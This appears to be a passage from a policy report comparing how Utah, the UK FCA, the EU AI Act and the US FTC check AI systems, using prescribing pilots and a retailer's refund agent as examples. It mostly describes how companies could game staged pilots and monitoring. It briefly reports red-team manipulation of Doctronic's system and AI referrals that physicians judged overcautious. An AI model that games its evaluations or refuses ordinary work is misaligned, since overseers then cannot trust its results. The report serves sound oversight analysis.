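| Conditional permission (Utah's prescribing pilots) | A company that needs the state to set a rule aside | From the first case | Reviewed decisions, monthly reports, incident reports |
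| Supervised live trial (UK Financial Conduct Authority) | Financial firms that volunteer | During a trial lasting months | A close view of how firms test and monitor their systems |
| Standing duty (EU AI Act) | Providers and users of "high-risk" systems | Mostly when an authority asks | Logs, technical documents, reports of serious incidents |
| Enforcement (US Federal Trade Commission) | A company under investigation | After the claim has reached buyers | Internal documents, testimony, the tests behind a claim |

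Giving refunds doesn't require a licence, so the retailer's vendor would probably face only the last of these. The other three still show what an outsider can ask for and how a company might get around it.

### Utah's permission to prescribe

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company and one product, for up to 12 months at first. In return, the company agrees to limits, reviews and reporting. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using such an agreement to let an AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults. The system can choose only from approved topical medicines and may not treat severe cases.

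The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company describe three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians review and approve every prescription before it goes out.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported side effect.

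ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last stage as a weekly sample, but the state and the company both say it is monthly. With monthly reviews, a fault that appears just after one review could continue for four weeks before the next.

According to Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to advance. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the first condition, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 25 disagreements in 500, it could be as high as about 7%. Some disagreements will only reflect a physician's preference for another cream, so these figures probably overstate the share of bad prescriptions. If physicians found no errors at all, the upper bound on the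 error rate would be about 3% after 100 prescriptions and about 0.6% after 500.

The condition on serious adverse events is strict, but 500 patients are too few to test it well. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing. The state partly makes up for this by restricting the system to low-risk medicines. It also requires companies to report a severe event within 24 hours, which pauses the system's independent prescribing and restores full physician review.

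The third stage gives much less protection against small clusters of errors. If four patients in a month receive the wrong prescription and none of them reports a problem, a 10% sample has about a 66% chance of missing all four.

### Results from Utah's first pilot

Utah has already published results from an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, also sets out three stages. A physician checks renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and reviews those for the next 1,000 patients after they are sent. In the final stage, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

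Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and it covered urgent care rather than prescription renewals. The pilot produced evidence on renewals, where the agreement rate was lower.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months of the pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

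For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals. The first physician accepted about 655 of these and questioned the other 65, which a second physician then reviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, which leaves about 22 that neither accepted.

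The single-physician figure of 91% is a fairer summary than the 97% figure, which is too high because nobody gave a second opinion on the 655 renewals that the first physician had accepted. The same problem arises in a shadow trial where reviewers recheck only the disagreements. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If a second physician had also questioned 9% of the accepted renewals, or 59 cases, both physicians would have accepted only 596 of the 720, or 83%.

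Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the sample, which was small. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status note, says the company rated the risk in disagreements as minor to moderate at most, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses. The state judged the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

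Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it launched. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still checking every renewal, and noted that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the health law scholar Michelle Mello also criticized the pilot for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

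The state also changed the rule for leaving the first stage. Originally, the whole system could advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have had only 25 cases, and even with no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 11%. With 250 error-free cases, the bound is about 1.2%. The retailer could apply the same rule to refunds, so that a good record on damaged kettles alone wouldn't qualify an agent to handle refunds for lost jewellery.

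### How a company could pass a staged pilot

A company can raise its agreement rate by having the AI decide fewer cases. Suppose Doctronic's system had also referred 40 of the 65 questioned renewals to a physician. It would then have recommended 680 renewals, with 25 questioned, and its agreement rate would have risen from 91% to 96%, enough to clear a 95% threshold like Nolla's. Referring a doubtful case is usually the safe choice, so a company that does this isn't necessarily cheating, but a regulator should consider both the agreement rate and the share of cases the AI decided. The original Doctronic agreement lists both measures and sets no pass mark for either.

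A company can also influence the result by choosing the reviewers. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. A physician who works for the company may be reluctant to delay the pilot's next stage. The state could instead send a random sample of requests, without the AI's recommendations, to physicians it chooses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that outside firms and academic organisations review decision logs and test the safeguards, and that the law requires it to audit companies during a pilot. It could make those audits more convincing by publishing the number of cases and disagreements, and who judged them.

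A company could also switch to a cheaper model once physicians read only a tenth of its prescriptions, so the system should return to the first stage whenever its model changes.

### The UK's supervised live trials

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, works with firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025) says that its regulatory and technical staff help these firms develop, assess and deploy their systems. The FCA is also using the scheme to explore "output-driven validation", or judging a system by what it produces. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, is the technical partner.

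The first group had seven firms, including Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The FCA says their projects included debt, financial advice and complaints handling. Complaints handling is probably the closest to the retailer's agent, since both involve deciding what an unhappy customer is owed. In April 2026, eight more firms began testing, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their projects include money laundering checks, support for people choosing investments, and agents that make payments.

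The firms are working on how to evaluate their systems, monitor them in live use and manage the risks. The FCA has not announced a common error rate or pass mark for them. A single standard probably wouldn't make sense for such different uses, since a missed case of money laundering and a clumsy explanation of a credit score are hardly comparable. But without common measures, outsiders can't tell whether a firm did well, and taking part doesn't show that its system met any standard.

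The FCA (2026) promised to report later that year on good and poor practice in financial AI. The second group's tests were due to finish by the end of 2026, and an evaluation of the scheme was due in the first quarter of 2027. Buyers will learn more from the report and the evaluation if the FCA includes the failures and how firms found them. A general recommendation to "monitor outputs" would add little to what the retailer already does.

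The main weakness is that firms volunteer. A bank that knows its agent performs badly has little reason to apply, so the results may make the industry look better than it is. But UK law already lets the FCA demand information from the firms it regulates and require them to pay for a report by an outside expert. It could use these powers on a few randomly chosen firms with similar agents and compare their results with those of the volunteers.

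Firms may also take unusual care during a trial. Suppose a bank's agent gets 2% of complaint decisions wrong, but a team watching the trial corrects three-quarters of the mistakes before customers see them. The error rate would be 0.5% during the trial and rise to 2% when the team left. The FCA could guard against this by asking for the error rate before and after human correction, and by requiring the same figures six months after the trial. The retailer should ask for both figures if its vendor offers results from a customer whose agent was closely supervised.

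### The EU's standing duties

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep evidence and lets national authorities demand it, whether or not a company has volunteered or asked for permission. High-risk systems include those used to choose job applicants or decide who can get credit. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to qualify, although the same vendor might sell a hiring agent that does.

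These duties have not started yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Until they start, a buyer who wants comparable records from a vendor has to get them through the contract.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people identify risks, follow the system's operation and monitor it after release. For most systems, though, the Act doesn't list the exact fields to record. A hiring agent could log every rejection without recording which version of the job requirements it applied, and an authority might then be unable to tell whether any of the rejections were justified.

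Providers and the organisations using their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the purpose of the system or another law requires it. That can be too short for an investigation. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the provider may already have deleted the relevant logs. Authorities could reduce this problem if they told companies to preserve logs as soon as a credible complaint reached the authorities.

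An authority that gives its reasons can demand the logs and technical documentation. It can also access the system's training and testing data where relevant to its work. It can demand the source code only if it needs it to judge whether the system complies and other ways of checking have failed or proved insufficient. EU product safety rules also let authorities inspect without notice and obtain products under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them use both powers remotely. An authority could therefore pose as an ordinary customer and send the agent disguised requests, as the retailer's testers do, without first negotiating the vendor's permission.

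The Act also requires "post-market monitoring", in which the provider collects and analyses information about how its system performs in use. The rules are easiest to exploit here, because the provider writes its own monitoring plan. For example, a vendor of hiring software might plan to review complaints every quarter. Rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected, so the vendor could follow this plan perfectly and find almost no problems.

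A stronger plan would commit the vendor to random sampling like the retailer's, and the authority could check the results by grading a sample of its own. If the vendor reports errors in 0.5% of cases and the authority finds 15 errors in 300, or 5%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner for the most serious ones. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Small mistakes may never meet this definition, even when there are hundreds of them. The deadline depends on when the provider learns of the incident, so a provider that looks less carefully can report later. Buyers can help by sending the provider a dated notice of each serious failure, which makes it hard for the provider to deny knowing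 about it.

Some vendors may try to avoid these duties by describing their product narrowly. The Act exempts certain systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, and the provider first assesses whether its own system qualifies. A vendor might say its hiring agent only "organises applications", although recruiters never open the ones it puts at the bottom. An authority can check this by comparing the agent's rankings with the recruiters' decisions. If 98% of the people interviewed came from the agent's top ten, the agent was doing more than organising applications.

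### Enforcement after a false claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act when a company makes a deceptive claim, but it doesn't approve AI agents before companies sell them. Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. The evidence they need depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing and what experts would consider adequate. If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the advertiser must have those tests.

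In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing found 53% on general-purpose text. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time on an even mix of human and AI writing. According to the FTC, Workado said it had trained the software on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been trained to handle only academic writing.

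The retailer's vendor could make the same mistake in good faith. A 0.8% error rate measured at a clothing shop with a one-page returns policy wouldn't support a claim about a shop that sells kettles, furniture and gift cards under three different policies. The retailer should ask what kinds of cases the vendor tested, as well as how many.

Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about how effective its detection products are unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado also had to notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. Because Workado paid no fine, a vendor might decide that an exaggerated figure is worth the risk, especially if the sales come years before any order. But Workado can face civil penalties if it breaks the order.

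The FTC can protect business buyers too. In August 2025, it sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could hold sales and customer-service calls in place of human staff. The FTC alleged that the company had misled entrepreneurs and small businesses about how much they could earn and whether they could get their money back, and that some had lost as much as $250,000. Air AI has since settled. The case was mainly about earnings and refund promises, so it offers less guidance than the Workado case on how to test an accuracy figure.

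People disagree about how far the FTC should go beyond policing false claims. In 2024, it took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate detailed fake customer reviews. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC orders that might burden AI innovation too heavily, and the agency set aside the Rytr order that December. Supporters of a narrower role argue that a company shouldn't be liable merely because customers could misuse a general tool. Critics reply that the maker is often best placed to prevent an obvious misuse. This dispute doesn't affect the retailer's case, because if the vendor advertises an error rate under 1% without evidence, the agency can treat the claim as ordinary deception.

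Investigators can obtain internal messages and test results that a buyer would never see, as the Nate and Presto cases showed. But an agent may keep making mistakes while they investigate, and one that gets 5% of the retailer's refund decisions wrong would make 9,600 wrong decisions in two years. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it used this power to ask seven companies how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It could send similar orders to vendors of customer-service agents and ask for the raw counts behind their resolution rates.

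A vendor can avoid much of this scrutiny by making vague claims, such as "human-level service", or by giving its best figures only in private sales calls. The retailer can ask for the figure in writing, along with the test report and the test date. It should keep these with the vendor's slides and emails. If the vendor first advertised the figure before the test, it needs to show what other evidence it had at the time.
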